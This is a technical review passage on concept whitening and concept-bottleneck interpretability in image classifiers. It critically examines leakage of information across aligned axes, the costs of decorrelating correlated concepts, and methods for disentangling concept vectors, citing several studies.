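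A score near 1 is ambiguous too. It may mean that the network does not use the concept, or that the later layers get the same information from another axis.

### The skin-lesion study

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 to recognise malignant skin lesions on 80% of 9,058 images from the ISIC archive and tested it on the rest. They chose two concepts, patient age under 20 and lesion size of at least 10 mm, because the archive records age and size. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for malignant and benign lesions, was 71.65% for the standard network and 72.26% with concept whitening, averaged over the possible positions of concept whitening in the network.

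Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening may have improved accuracy by acting as a regulariser, because the standard network's axes were very strongly correlated on these images. The gain is small, though, and with about 1,800 test images, a single accuracy of this size has a standard error of about one percentage point from sampling alone. It is safe to conclude only that concept whitening did not harm accuracy.

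The axes did less well than on Places365. The age axis had a higher AUC than the fitted concept vectors and the best filter, but for size all methods were about equal. Shuffling the age axis had almost no effect on the diagnosis. The size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the 512 axes.

The most important axis was the unassigned axis 76, which seemed to respond to the borders of lesions. Chen and colleagues inferred this by covering patches of the axis's ten highest-ranked images and recording which patches lowered the activation most. They treat this as a result to follow up, and propose that a physician label irregular borders so that an axis for them can be trained and tested.

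Later accounts make stronger claims. In their talk, Chen and colleagues summarise the finding as "boundary > size > age" and say that doctors agree. Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’* (2020) describes irregular borders as a concept the network seemed to have formed on its own, and quotes Rudin as saying that the method "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset".

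Ten images are weak evidence for that. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to look for a common pattern in the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. Both annotators found one for 80% of neurons, but also for 82% of random directions, and for only 14% of random sets of sentences. The patterns also changed with the source of the text. In one collection, a neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, while in another they described historical events with dates. Image classifiers may be less prone to this, since Bau and colleagues found many fewer detectors after rotating the axes, but the evidence for axis 76 is still only ten images from one dataset.

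A network would have to look at a lesion's border to judge its size, as well as to judge whether the border is irregular. Comparing the axis values of same-sized lesions with regular and irregular borders would distinguish these two readings, using only the labels that Chen and colleagues propose to collect.

### An airplane axis without airplanes

The "airplane" axis in layer 2 responds to pale objects on blue backgrounds, which were the best substitute for airplanes that the rotation could find there. Looking for such substitutes is a useful way to explore a layer. But each axis is named after the example pictures supplied for it, even though what it represents depends on what the layer can compute. "Pale object on blue" would be a more accurate name for this axis, and shuffling it would measure how much the network relies on those colours, not on airplanes.

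The axes matched their concepts better in deeper layers. With the new layer in position 12, the horse axis responded to parts of pictures resembling horses' legs, and in position 16 it responded to the horse's body. When buses and cars were both concepts, their axes distinguished them.

Even so, the axes in the later layers may include more than their names suggest. Chen and colleagues followed a photograph of a sunset through the network. In layer 2, its warm colours placed it high on the bed axis and low on the airplane axis. It rose on the airplane axis in later layers, and they suggest that the network may use skies to detect airplanes. If so, the airplane axis is responding to the sky in the photograph. Zhou and Gerych expect this because each axis follows the average of its example pictures, and pictures of airplanes tend to include sky.

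The sunset's path may look more dramatic than it is, for two reasons. First, Chen and colleagues plotted percentile ranks instead of activation values because most pictures have values close to zero, so a small change in value can move a picture a long way up the ranking. Second, the path joins points from separately trained networks, each with the concept whitening layer in a different position, although Duke Today describes it as one picture passing through one network. The comparison is still reasonable because all the networks started from the same pretrained weights.

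The dataset also affects what an axis appears to represent. When Places365 had no pictures of a concept, the top pictures on that concept's axis showed the closest match in the dataset. Slats and wood textures ranked highest on the "bench" axis, and tents ranked highest on the "umbrella" axis.

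## Do the aligned axes also carry other concepts?

In at least one network, the aligned axes also carried other concepts. Chen and colleagues measured how well each axis detects its own concept, but they never probed an axis for other concepts. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues probed the axes of a small network and could read three different concepts from every axis. A layer can therefore pass the original purity checks and still mix its concepts, though one small network is not enough to tell how common this is.

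### A probe on one axis at a time

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to classify whether handwritten MNIST digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4. The three concepts were "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3". The network had five convolutional layers, the last with 8 channels. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the batch normalisation after the last convolution with a concept whitening layer from Chen and colleagues' published code. They assigned one axis each to "is 1" and "is 2" but deliberately left out "is 3", so six of the eight axes had no assigned concept.

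They report a trial in which the layer passed all three original checks. The axes were less correlated than in an ordinary network, examples of different concepts were less similar, and both aligned axes had an AUC above 0.9.

They then trained a probe with two convolutional layers (16 and 32 filters) and a linear output, and gave it the map of just one axis. The probe predicted each of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy from any of the eight axes, aligned or not.

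If the six digits are equally common, always answering "not a 2" is right 83% of the time. Knowing whether the digit is a 1 does not improve on that, because "not a 2" is still the best guess either way. The "is 1" axis therefore carried much more information about 2s than its own label does, so it was not exclusive to its concept. The concept was not confined to its axis either, since the probe could find the 1s from any of the other seven axes.

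Mahinpei and colleagues also found that the output node gave a weight of 0.874 to the aligned axis for "is 1" and 0.056 to the one for "is 2". The two concepts matter equally for the task, since either one makes the digit less than 4. Anyone who took the weights as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that 1s matter about sixteen times as much as 2s.

(The paper states the task's rule as a sum of the three concepts greater than 1. That cannot be literal, because no digit is both a 1 and a 2, so the sum never exceeds 1. The rule presumably means a sum of at least 1. "Greater than 1" is correct for another experiment in the same paper, and may have been copied from there.)

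### How much weight can one trial bear?

Mahinpei and colleagues picked this trial because both concepts had been aligned in it. In most trials, one axis reached an AUC above 0.8 while the other did not improve. The selection is fair for their purpose, since a single counterexample shows that the three checks don't guarantee pure axes. But one selected trial can't show how often axes are impure. The failed trials also point to a problem with the method itself, which often could not align even two concepts in this network.

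In a layer with 8 channels rather than 512, each channel has to help with several digits, so some mixing is also to be expected. Incomplete whitening probably doesn't explain the mixing, because whitening is easier in a small layer. With eight axes, five steps of IterNorm bring a direction of average variance to 0.998.

A more serious gap is that Mahinpei and colleagues report no such probe on the ordinary network. Each axis produces a map, in effect a small filtered picture of the digit. If the convolutions preserve the size of the image, the map has 7 × 7 = 49 values, and a 49-pixel picture of a digit may well be recognisable. An ordinary channel might therefore give the same result, so we cannot tell whether concept whitening increased or reduced the leakage (the extra information on an axis).

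The uneven weights need a different explanation from the one Mahinpei and colleagues give. They argue that the later layers can use everything in the map, whereas the AUC uses a single number. That is true of many networks, but this one applies max-pooling after the whitening layer, averages each map and passes only one number per axis to the output node. This is almost exactly the number that Chen and colleagues use to score an axis.

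The network probably recognised 2s from its unassigned axes. Training on the main task would favour an axis that responds to all digits below 4, and with such an axis the network would have little need for the "is 2" axis. In that case, the weight of 0.056 correctly measures how little the network uses the "is 2" axis, but it would be a mistake to assume that the network represents 2s only on that axis.

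### A map holds more than its summary

Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons why the checks missed the leakage. The first is that a map contains far more information than the single number that summarises it. For example, one 4 × 4 map might have 1s down the left column and another might have 1s along the top row, with 0s everywhere else in both.

| Summary | Left column | Top row |
|---|---|---|
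| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of positives | 1 | 1 |
| Mean after 2 × 2 max-pooling | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of the four summaries that Chen and colleagues considered can distinguish these maps, but a convolution that responds to vertical strokes can. If this were the "is 2" axis, both pictures would get the same "is 2" score, even though the pattern would show which one was more likely to be a 1.

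Whitening does not affect this kind of information, because it treats each location as a separate example and removes correlations between channels at the same location. The calculation doesn't depend on how one channel's values are arranged across the picture.

This matters for the larger networks in the original experiments. When the concept whitening layer is in the 16th layer of ResNet18, the convolution after it receives the complete maps, but the AUC of 0.993 for airplanes is computed only from summaries of those maps.

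### Uncorrelated axes can depend on each other

The second reason applies even when each axis is a single number. Suppose that $x$ measures how much brighter or darker a photograph is than average, and follows a standard bell curve. Another axis measures how unusual the exposure is, in either direction:

$$y = \frac{x^2 - 1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both axes have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is zero because positive and negative values of $x$ cancel, as with $a$ and $a^2$ earlier. ZCA whitening would therefore leave both axes unchanged.

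Yet $x$ determines $y$ completely. Only 32% of all photographs have a positive $y$, but every photograph with $x = 2$ or $x = -2$ has $y = 2.12$.

Setting the negative values on both axes to zero, as the usual activation function does, raises the correlation between the axes from 0 to 0.43. After whitening, a correlation chart doesn't show this dependence, but the next layer can still use it.

The MNIST experiment does not separate the two mechanisms, because the probe received whole maps and the first mechanism alone could explain its accuracy. Repeating the test with only each axis's summary number would show how much leakage remains without the spatial pattern.

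### Why a graded score leaks

A single score can also carry information beyond its concept because it is graded. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with an ordinary concept bottleneck. They removed all 4s and 5s from MNIST, balanced the odd and even digits, and trained a network on the concepts "is 4" and "is 5", so every correct label was "no". A second network, given only the two predicted probabilities, classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance.

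The probabilities depended on how far each picture lay from the boundary the first network had learned for each concept. Some digits that aren't 4s look more like a 4 than others do. The "is 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the pictures varied most, and that direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, obtained a similar result with a different second model, which classified each picture by its three nearest neighbours. The model was 67.3% accurate with the graded scores and 50.5% accurate when they rounded each score to yes or no.

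How much information leaks depends on the form of the concept scores. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, with artificial data, the true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. Predicted concepts gave 95.9% when the scores could take any value, and 89.5% when a sigmoid kept them between 0 and 1. Scores along the axes of a concept whitening layer are not bounded this way, so they probably leak more easily than probabilities do.

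The problem persists in newer models. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by retraining models with the concept labels shuffled among the pictures, so that the labels carry no information about the picture or the answer. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the concepts. The paper reports strong leakage in a model that reads continuous concept scores, and no sign of it in the model it proposes.

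### Do spare axes draw the leakage away?

A network's named axes might carry other information only because the network has no other axes to carry it. If so, the unassigned axes of concept whitening should help. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this idea in a concept bottleneck, using artificial data with three independent concepts, each either present or absent. The label was "yes" when at least two were present. They trained one model with all three concepts, one with only two, and one with two concepts and a spare unit. They then measured how well each model's first two units predicted the third concept, where an AUC of 0.5 means no leakage.

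| Model | AUC of unit 1 for concept 3 | AUC of unit 2 for concept 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three named units | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Two named units | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Two named units and a spare | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Mahinpei and colleagues correctly conclude that a spare unit does not prevent leakage, but it did remove more than half of the extra leakage caused by leaving out a concept. The remaining leakage was close to the level in the model with all three concepts, where no leakage was needed.

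They also say that the spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, because its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4. But an average near 0.5 does not show here that the unit carried no information about the concept.

An AUC can only vary that much if some runs score near 0 and others near 1. An AUC near 0 means the unit detects the concept almost perfectly, but with its sign reversed. Training doesn't fix the sign of a spare unit, so the unit may well have learned the concept in many of the runs.

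### Passing on only one number

If the maps cause the problem, a designer could pass only each map's summary to the later layers. Mahinpei and colleagues imply this solution when they warn that the AUC is reliable only if the rest of the model receives the same values used to calculate it.

This would close off the first mechanism, but the later layers would lose all information about where things are in the picture, so the remedy is practical only near the end of a network. It also does not address dependence between axes or graded scores. The parity experiment used only one number per concept, and information still leaked.

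Rounding each score to yes or no goes further, and in the parity experiment it stopped the leak. But it discards the network's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the ambiguous cases had one answer and all other cases had the other. Accuracy was 99.7% with graded scores and 51.9% with rounded ones.

The proposed compromise is to run the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, round the scores each time, and average the results. This restored accuracy to 95.2% on that dataset and kept it at 50.2% on the parity task. On another dataset with ambiguous concepts, accuracy reached only 59.5%, so the method doesn't always recover the useful information.

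In concept whitening, rounding the values on the named axes would stop small differences in those values from carrying extra information, but hundreds of unassigned axes could still carry the same concepts. Rounding is better suited to a strict bottleneck, which has no unassigned axes.

### Penalising shared information

Mahinpei and colleagues recommend a penalty on mutual information when the concepts are believed to be independent. Mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the multi-information of two variables, and it measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Such a penalty would detect the dependence between $x$ and $x^2$, which correlation misses.

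Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared such a penalty with IterNorm. Their networks had named concept units and a residual, a set of free units much like the unassigned axes of concept whitening. The penalty uses a helper model that predicts the residual from the concepts. If the helper predicts a picture's own residual better than other pictures' residuals, the concepts and the residual share information, and the main network is trained to reduce the difference.

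Zabounidis and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on their named units by replacing each picture's concept values with those of another picture chosen at random. A network that relies on those values should then do badly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the swap.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free residual | 59 | 75 | 67 |
| IterNorm | 59 | 60 | 38 |
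| Mutual information penalty | 8 | 19 | 40 |
| No residual | 1 | 2 | 39 |

On CIFAR-100, where the concepts were 20 broad groups of classes, IterNorm made no difference, and the network made almost no use of its concept units. The penalty made the network depend on them. On birds, the penalty also did far better than IterNorm, though its 19% is still well above the 2% of a network without a residual. IterNorm did as well as the penalty only on the knee X-rays.

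This is the most direct evidence here that removing correlation is not enough. One weakness is that Zabounidis and colleagues mention two steps as a suitable setting for IterNorm, and two steps whiten a layer only slightly. But a separate penalty on the correlations between concepts and residual did no better on CIFAR-100 or birds, which suggests that the remaining dependence was largely nonlinear. Their networks also had no concept rotation, so the numbers do not carry over directly to concept whitening. Zabounidis and colleagues say it is unclear how much IterNorm helped Chen and colleagues disentangle concepts.

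The penalty lowered accuracy in ordinary use by about three points on birds and four on knee X-rays compared with IterNorm. It also cannot guarantee that each axis has one meaning because, as with ICA, axes that mix independent Gaussian concepts can also be independent. Where concepts occur together, forcing their axes to be independent would distort them.

Two papers from 2026 penalise information in other places. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) trains the concept units to predict the concepts and the answer while limiting how much information they carry about the picture. In a standard jointly trained bottleneck, this raised accuracy on birds from 70.8% to 72.7%. The paper also reports less leakage, but the higher accuracy isn't evidence of that, because leakage can also raise accuracy. Training the units to predict the answer may even encourage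 leakage.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) targets the fault more directly. Its penalty grows when the predicted concepts reveal either more or less about the answer than the true concept labels do, so it leaves legitimate information alone. It would not necessarily remove information that is irrelevant to the answer, such as a bed's colour encoded on an airplane axis.

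### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate network needs some information from outside the list. For example, if nobody has labelled "scales", a network restricted to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles, however well it has learned the rest.

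Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $X$ be the picture, $Y$ the answer and $C$ the true concepts. Each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ consists of a part $\bar{C}_i$ that people can set by hand and a remainder $R_i$, and $R$ is all the remainders together. The conditions are

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

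where the bar means "given" and $-i$ means all concepts except the $i$th. Under the first condition, the remainders supply everything about the answer that the concepts lack. The second requires the part that people can set to contribute as much as the true concept would. If the remainder held a second copy of "hooked beak", the adjustable part would add nothing, and the condition would fail.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises wrong answers when all concepts have their correct values. The main test used bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A network with those 22 concept units and 500 free units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck trained to avoid leakage. The two detected the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939 respectively. The first network's answers also still improved when people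 corrected its concepts.

It also seemed to use the concepts similarly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each network. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, compared with 4.5 for two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, 2.0 matched.

These results make a good case for giving a network free units and training it to respond to corrections, but a weaker case for impure axes. The extra information in this network was in 500 separate units, whereas the problem in the MNIST experiment was that the named axes themselves contained information about other concepts. The MNIST layer would also probably fail the second condition, because the other seven maps already contained any information the "is 1" axis could add.

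Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky networks stop responding to corrections, and that leakage may do harm when new pictures differ from the training data. The paper also argues that even a strict bottleneck can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems wrong, because if a network computes its answer from 22 concepts alone, those concepts fully explain the answer, even when it names the wrong bird. Using free units means giving up that full explanation in exchange for accuracy.

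Concept whitening already makes this exchange through its unassigned axes, but its training loss doesn't penalise the network for ignoring a corrected concept. Adding such a penalty would require pictures labelled with both the concepts and the answer, and Chen and colleagues designed the method to work without them.

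## What happens when the concepts themselves are correlated?

Whitening makes the axes of a layer uncorrelated, but many concepts are correlated in image data. Airplanes, for example, usually appear with sky. Suppose 40% of the photographs in a dataset show both an airplane and sky, 40% show neither, 10% show only an airplane, and 10% show only sky. The two labels then have a correlation of 0.6. Two axes, one matching each label perfectly, would also have a correlation of 0.6, so a whitened layer cannot contain both.

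Chen and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their paper that complete decorrelation may be too strong a requirement for some tasks. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) worked out the drawbacks of this requirement in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*.

### The best rotation in one calculation

To find the cost, we need to know the best rotation a whitened layer allows. Take a fixed, whitened layer and put the average activations of the $k$ concepts, $m_1, \dots, m_k$, side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. If $Q_k$ holds the first $k$ axes, the objective of concept whitening is the trace of $Q_k^TA$. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition,

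$$A = U S V^T,$$

where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values, none of them negative. The best axes are

$$Q_k = U V^T.$$

The objective equals the trace of $S\,(V^TQ_k^TU)$, which is the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by the corresponding diagonal entry of $V^TQ_k^TU$. These entries cannot exceed 1, because $U$, $V$ and $Q_k$ all have perpendicular unit columns. Choosing $Q_k = UV^T$ makes every diagonal entry exactly 1, which maximises the objective.

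Łazęcka and Szczurek maximise the covariance between each axis and its label instead of the average activation of the concept's examples. For a yes-or-no concept that occurs in a fraction $p$ of the inputs, the two differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ if the examples are representative, so their version gives common concepts more weight.

Chen and colleagues are right that such problems are generally NP-hard, but this one is easy with plain averages. With max-pooling, the calculation works only while the locations that supply the largest values stay fixed, so one could alternate between choosing the locations and solving for the axes. The objective would never fall, but the procedure could end at a rotation that is not the best overall.

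Chen and colleagues instead adjust the axes in small steps. This helps during training, when the layer keeps changing and a sudden jump to a new set of axes could disrupt the later layers.

### Two concepts at a cosine of 0.6

Suppose the whitened averages of two concepts are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6, such as (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). They are 53 degrees apart, but the axes of a whitened layer must be 90 degrees apart. The best pair of axes divides the 37-degree difference equally, so each axis lies about 18 degrees outside its concept's average.

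Łazęcka and Szczurek compare these decorrelated axes with three alternatives. Unconstrained axes only need a variance of 1, so each can point directly at its own concept. Exclusive axes must each be perpendicular to the other concept's average, which puts them 37 degrees from their own concept's average. Intermediate axes lie between the decorrelated and unconstrained ones, at a position set by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1.

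| Axes | Response to own concept | Response to the other | Correlation between the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0.80 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Decorrelated | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Intermediate, $\lambda = 1/2$ | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Unconstrained | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each decorrelated axis loses 5% of its response to its own concept, which seems small. It also still responds to the other concept, because whitening removes the correlation between the axes but not between each axis and the other axis's concept.

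Łazęcka and Szczurek's definition of "exclusive" is stricter than exclusivity in the four senses of correspondence, because it requires the airplane axis to be uncorrelated with sky. Exclusivity in the four senses allows the airplane axis to carry as much information about sky as the airplane label does, and the unconstrained axis can meet that standard.

The costs are easier to see in single pictures. If a layer holds the airplane and sky labels exactly, the numbers in the table also apply to the photographs described at the start. These are their values on the airplane axis:

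| Photograph | Unconstrained | Decorrelated | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane in the sky | 1 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Airplane in a hangar | 1 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Sky, no airplane | −1 | −1.58 | −2 |
| Neither | −1 | −0.79 | −0.5 |

On the decorrelated axis, an airplane in a hangar scores twice as high as an airplane in flight. The axis has to subtract some sky from the airplane score to cancel the correlation, and this lowers the scores of the most typical airplanes. On the exclusive axis, the hangar airplane scores four times as high. All three axes have an AUC of 1, so the usual test of detection does not show these differences.

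### The theorem

Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that the order in the example holds in general. Let $Z$ be the activations and $Y$ the labels, with one label per axis and each label scaled to variance 1. A linear transformation $T$ turns the activations into new axes, also with variance 1. Its alignment $J(T)$ is the sum of the correlations between each axis and its own label. The result depends on one matrix,

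$$M = \left(\Sigma_{ZY}^T\,\Sigma_Z^{-1}\,\Sigma_{ZY}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_Z$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma_{ZY}$ holds the covariances between activations and labels. In the photograph example, $M^2$ is simply the correlation matrix of the two labels. The best possible correlation between axis $p$ and its label is then:

| Axes | Correlation with own label |
|---|---|
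| Exclusive | $1/\sqrt{(M^{-2})_{pp}}$ |
| Decorrelated | $M_{pp}$ |
| Unconstrained | $\sqrt{(M^2)_{pp}}$ |

The theorem assumes that the activations vary in every direction and that $\Sigma_{ZY}$ has full rank. It states that

$$J(T_{\text{exclusive}}) \le J(T_{\text{decorrelated}}) \le J(T_\lambda) \le J(T_{\text{unconstrained}}),$$

and that $J(T_\lambda)$ never falls as $\lambda$ rises. All of these are equal only if $M$ is diagonal, which means that the labels point in perpendicular directions in the whitened layer. The same order holds for each axis separately, so no concept gains from decorrelation at another's expense.

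It is no surprise that the unconstrained axes come out on top, since removing a constraint cannot lower a maximum. The comparison between exclusive and decorrelated axes does need a proof, because neither constraint includes the other. It takes two applications of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which give

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(M^{-2})_{pp}}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{(M^{-1})_{pp}} \;\le\; M_{pp}.$$

The more correlated the labels are, the less closely the axes match them. For two labels that the layer represents exactly, raising their correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 would lower each axis's correlation with its own label to 0.85 for the decorrelated axes and 0.44 for the exclusive ones. The match also worsens as the number of related concepts grows. With ten labels that all correlate with each other at 0.6, the figures would be 0.82 and 0.66.

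Sometimes exclusive axes, each correlated with only one concept, do not exist. In one of Łazęcka and Szczurek's simulations, each pair of five labels has a correlation of −0.25, and the five labels always add up to the same total. The other four labels therefore determine the fifth, so an axis uncorrelated with those four is also uncorrelated with the fifth. The same happens with any complete set of mutually exclusive categories.

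### Tests on image models and tumours

Łazęcka and Szczurek applied the transformations to three pretrained image models without retraining them. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, DINOv2 was trained on pictures without labels, and ViT was trained to classify pictures. Each model represents a picture as 768 numbers. They tested the transformations using 2,000 small photographs and 20 labels for kinds of animal.

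For all three models, the new axes matched the labels much better than the best existing dimensions did, and the four kinds of axes ranked in the predicted order. Rotating the original numbers without whitening them produced axes that were more correlated with each other than even the unconstrained axes were.

These models test the formulas well, but they are only a mild test of the conflict because each picture has at most one of the animal labels, which leaves the labels barely correlated. If each animal made up 5% of the pictures, the correlation between any two labels would be only −0.05. Larger differences between the four kinds of axes probably come from animals that the models represent as similar. Labels that often apply to the same picture, such as "airplane" and "sky", would be a harder test.

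Łazęcka and Szczurek also built the transformations into a statistical model called informed factor analysis, which uses a few hidden factors to explain a dataset and ties some of them to known labels. The procedure fits the factors, transforms them with a chosen $\lambda$, and refits the rest of the model around them. In simulations with 500 observations and five labels, a higher $\lambda$ made the factors match their labels better but also made them more correlated with each other. The match improved most when the labels were strongly correlated.

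The same trade-off appeared in data on 150 breast cancer patients, with measurements of two kinds of RNA and of proteins, and three tumour subtypes as labels. The unconstrained end of the range also explained the most variation per factor, and the decorrelated end explained the least. So in these data, decorrelating the factors made them describe both the measurements and the labels less well.

### Letting some axes stay correlated

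Chen and colleagues suggest sorting the concepts into broad topics and allowing axes to be correlated only within a topic. The layer's covariance matrix would then be block diagonal, with one square block per topic along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If airplane and sky shared a topic, for example, their axes could be correlated.

The idea suits concepts that fall into natural families, such as the kinds of beak for which Barton and colleagues group their axes. It is less suitable for scenes, where correlations form chains. Sky appears with kites, kites with beaches, and beaches with boats, so any division into topics separates some related concepts, and decorrelation still does its full harm to those. A block also leaves more choices open than a whitened layer does, because any invertible linear transformation within the block, not just a rotation, keeps the zeros in place. The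 example pictures therefore have to determine more. Chen and colleagues leave the idea to future work.

A simpler option is to whiten only part of the way. *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening* (2026) replaces the whitening matrix $W$ with

$$W_\alpha = \alpha W + (1-\alpha) I,$$

where $\alpha = 1$ gives full whitening. For measurements of matching regions in the left and right halves of the brain, it uses $\alpha = 0.3$, to keep correlations that help distinguish the classes. Applied to the earlier pair of channels with a correlation of 0.8, this setting would lower the correlation only to 0.61. Partial whitening keeps some correlation between the axes, but somebody still has to decide how much.

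### Making concept vectors perpendicular after training

Correlated concepts also cause problems for concept vectors that researchers fit to an already trained network. Nothing forces these vectors apart, so the vectors for correlated concepts come out similar. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Neckties and moustaches both occur mostly in pictures of men, and their concept vectors overlap.

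Their remedy is to adjust all the vectors together. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, they add the penalty

$$\alpha\,\lVert CC^T - I \rVert_F^2,$$

which is $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of $CC^T - I$. It is zero only when all the vectors are perpendicular. The rest of the loss keeps each vector close to the difference between the average activations with and without its concept. A variant gives chosen pairs of concepts more weight.

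In two image classifiers, the 40 vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular within 300 training passes. The average AUC usually rose a little at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. With moderate values of $\alpha$, the vectors in one of the networks became perpendicular and detected their concepts slightly better on average. With very large values, the AUC dropped sharply.

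The averages hide differences between concepts. "Pale skin" gained the most, "young" lost the most, and "black hair" hardly changed. Such differences are expected because the penalty treats both concepts in a pair alike. If the moustache vector partly represents neckties but the necktie vector is accurate, the penalty may still move both.

Perpendicular vectors can still produce correlated scores. The scores of a set of pictures along two vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$ have covariance $c_1^T\Sigma c_2$, which also depends on $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations. For example, the two channels with a correlation of 0.8 lie on perpendicular axes. Being perpendicular and being uncorrelated are equivalent only in a whitened layer, where $\Sigma = I$.

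The near-perfect perpendicularity shows only that the penalty worked. Two further tests show how the adjusted vectors can be used. In the first, Erogullari and colleagues edited faces by moving an image generator's internal representation along the necktie vector. The ordinary vector added a necktie but also moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted one added mainly the necktie. They illustrate this with a few pictures, so it is hard to know how reliable the improvement is.

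The second test is more convincing. They stamped a date on 40% of the training pictures of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that the network would learn to use the stamp as a shortcut. They also put a white box in half of the stamped pictures and in 10% of the rest. They tried to remove the shortcut by subtracting the activations along the timestamp vector. With the ordinary vector, accuracy on stamped pictures improved slightly, but accuracy on clean pictures fell considerably, because the subtraction also removed related features. With the adjusted vector, the network did well on both. However, a timestamp and a box are easy to tell apart visually, and a "young" vector may be harder to separate from its correlates without damaging it.

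### Estimating all the concepts together

Zhou and Gerych identify two reasons why concept vectors overlap. The network may represent the concepts along similar directions, or the directions may be perpendicular but the estimates are too similar because the concepts occur together. Suppose an airplane moves the activations along (1, 0) and sky moves them along (0, 1). In the photographs with a correlation of 0.6, the difference between photographs with and without airplanes points along (1, 0.6), because most of the airplane photographs also contain sky. The difference for sky points along (0.6, 1). These estimates have a cosine of 0.88, even though the true directions are perpendicular.

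Their method, ConceptBasis, corrects the estimates by predicting the activations from all the concept labels at once:

$$B = \left(\frac{Y^TY}{n} + \alpha I\right)^{-1}\frac{Y^TZ}{n}.$$

Here $Y$ contains the centred labels of $n$ pictures and $Z$ contains their centred activations. The small constant $\alpha$ stabilises the result when labels are rare or strongly correlated. Each row of $B$ estimates how the activations change with one concept while the others stay the same. In the example, with $\alpha = 0$, the rows would be exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1).

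This corrects the estimates but doesn't change the representation. To change it as well, Zhou and Gerych train two small networks, called adapters, on the output of their image-and-caption model. The training pushes the estimated directions apart while keeping pictures and captions matched.

They used object photographs and 256 concepts, mostly properties such as colour and material, and tested on kinds of object not in the training set. In the main test, they took ten concepts known to apply to an object, added up each picture's scores for them, and checked whether the object's picture ranked among the top five of 278. Guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. The table compares adapters trained in different ways, with all directions estimated by joint regression.

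| Directions pushed apart in training | Overlap | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| None, then replaced by the nearest perpendicular set | 0 | 65.7% |
| Group-average directions | 0.109 | 51.8% |
| Joint-regression directions (ConceptBasis) | 0.057 | 72.8% |

An overlap of 0.057 is very low, since randomly chosen directions in 256 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.063. Matching pictures with captions worked about as well as before, with a success rate of 96.7% instead of 96.8%.

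The method in the second row is the closest to concept whitening, because it finds the nearest perpendicular set using the same calculation as the best rotation above. It removes all the overlap between the directions but achieves only about half of the improvement. Zhou and Gerych take this to mean that perpendicular axes cannot fully undo an overlap in the representation itself.

But concepts can be combined without low overlap. When Zhou and Gerych trained the adapters directly on the ten-concept task, success rose to 82.2%, with an overlap of 0.104. Those directions also detected single concepts better than ConceptBasis did, with an average AUC of 0.900 against 0.868. The main potential benefit of low overlap is that people could edit one concept without disturbing others, but Zhou and Gerych do not test any edits.

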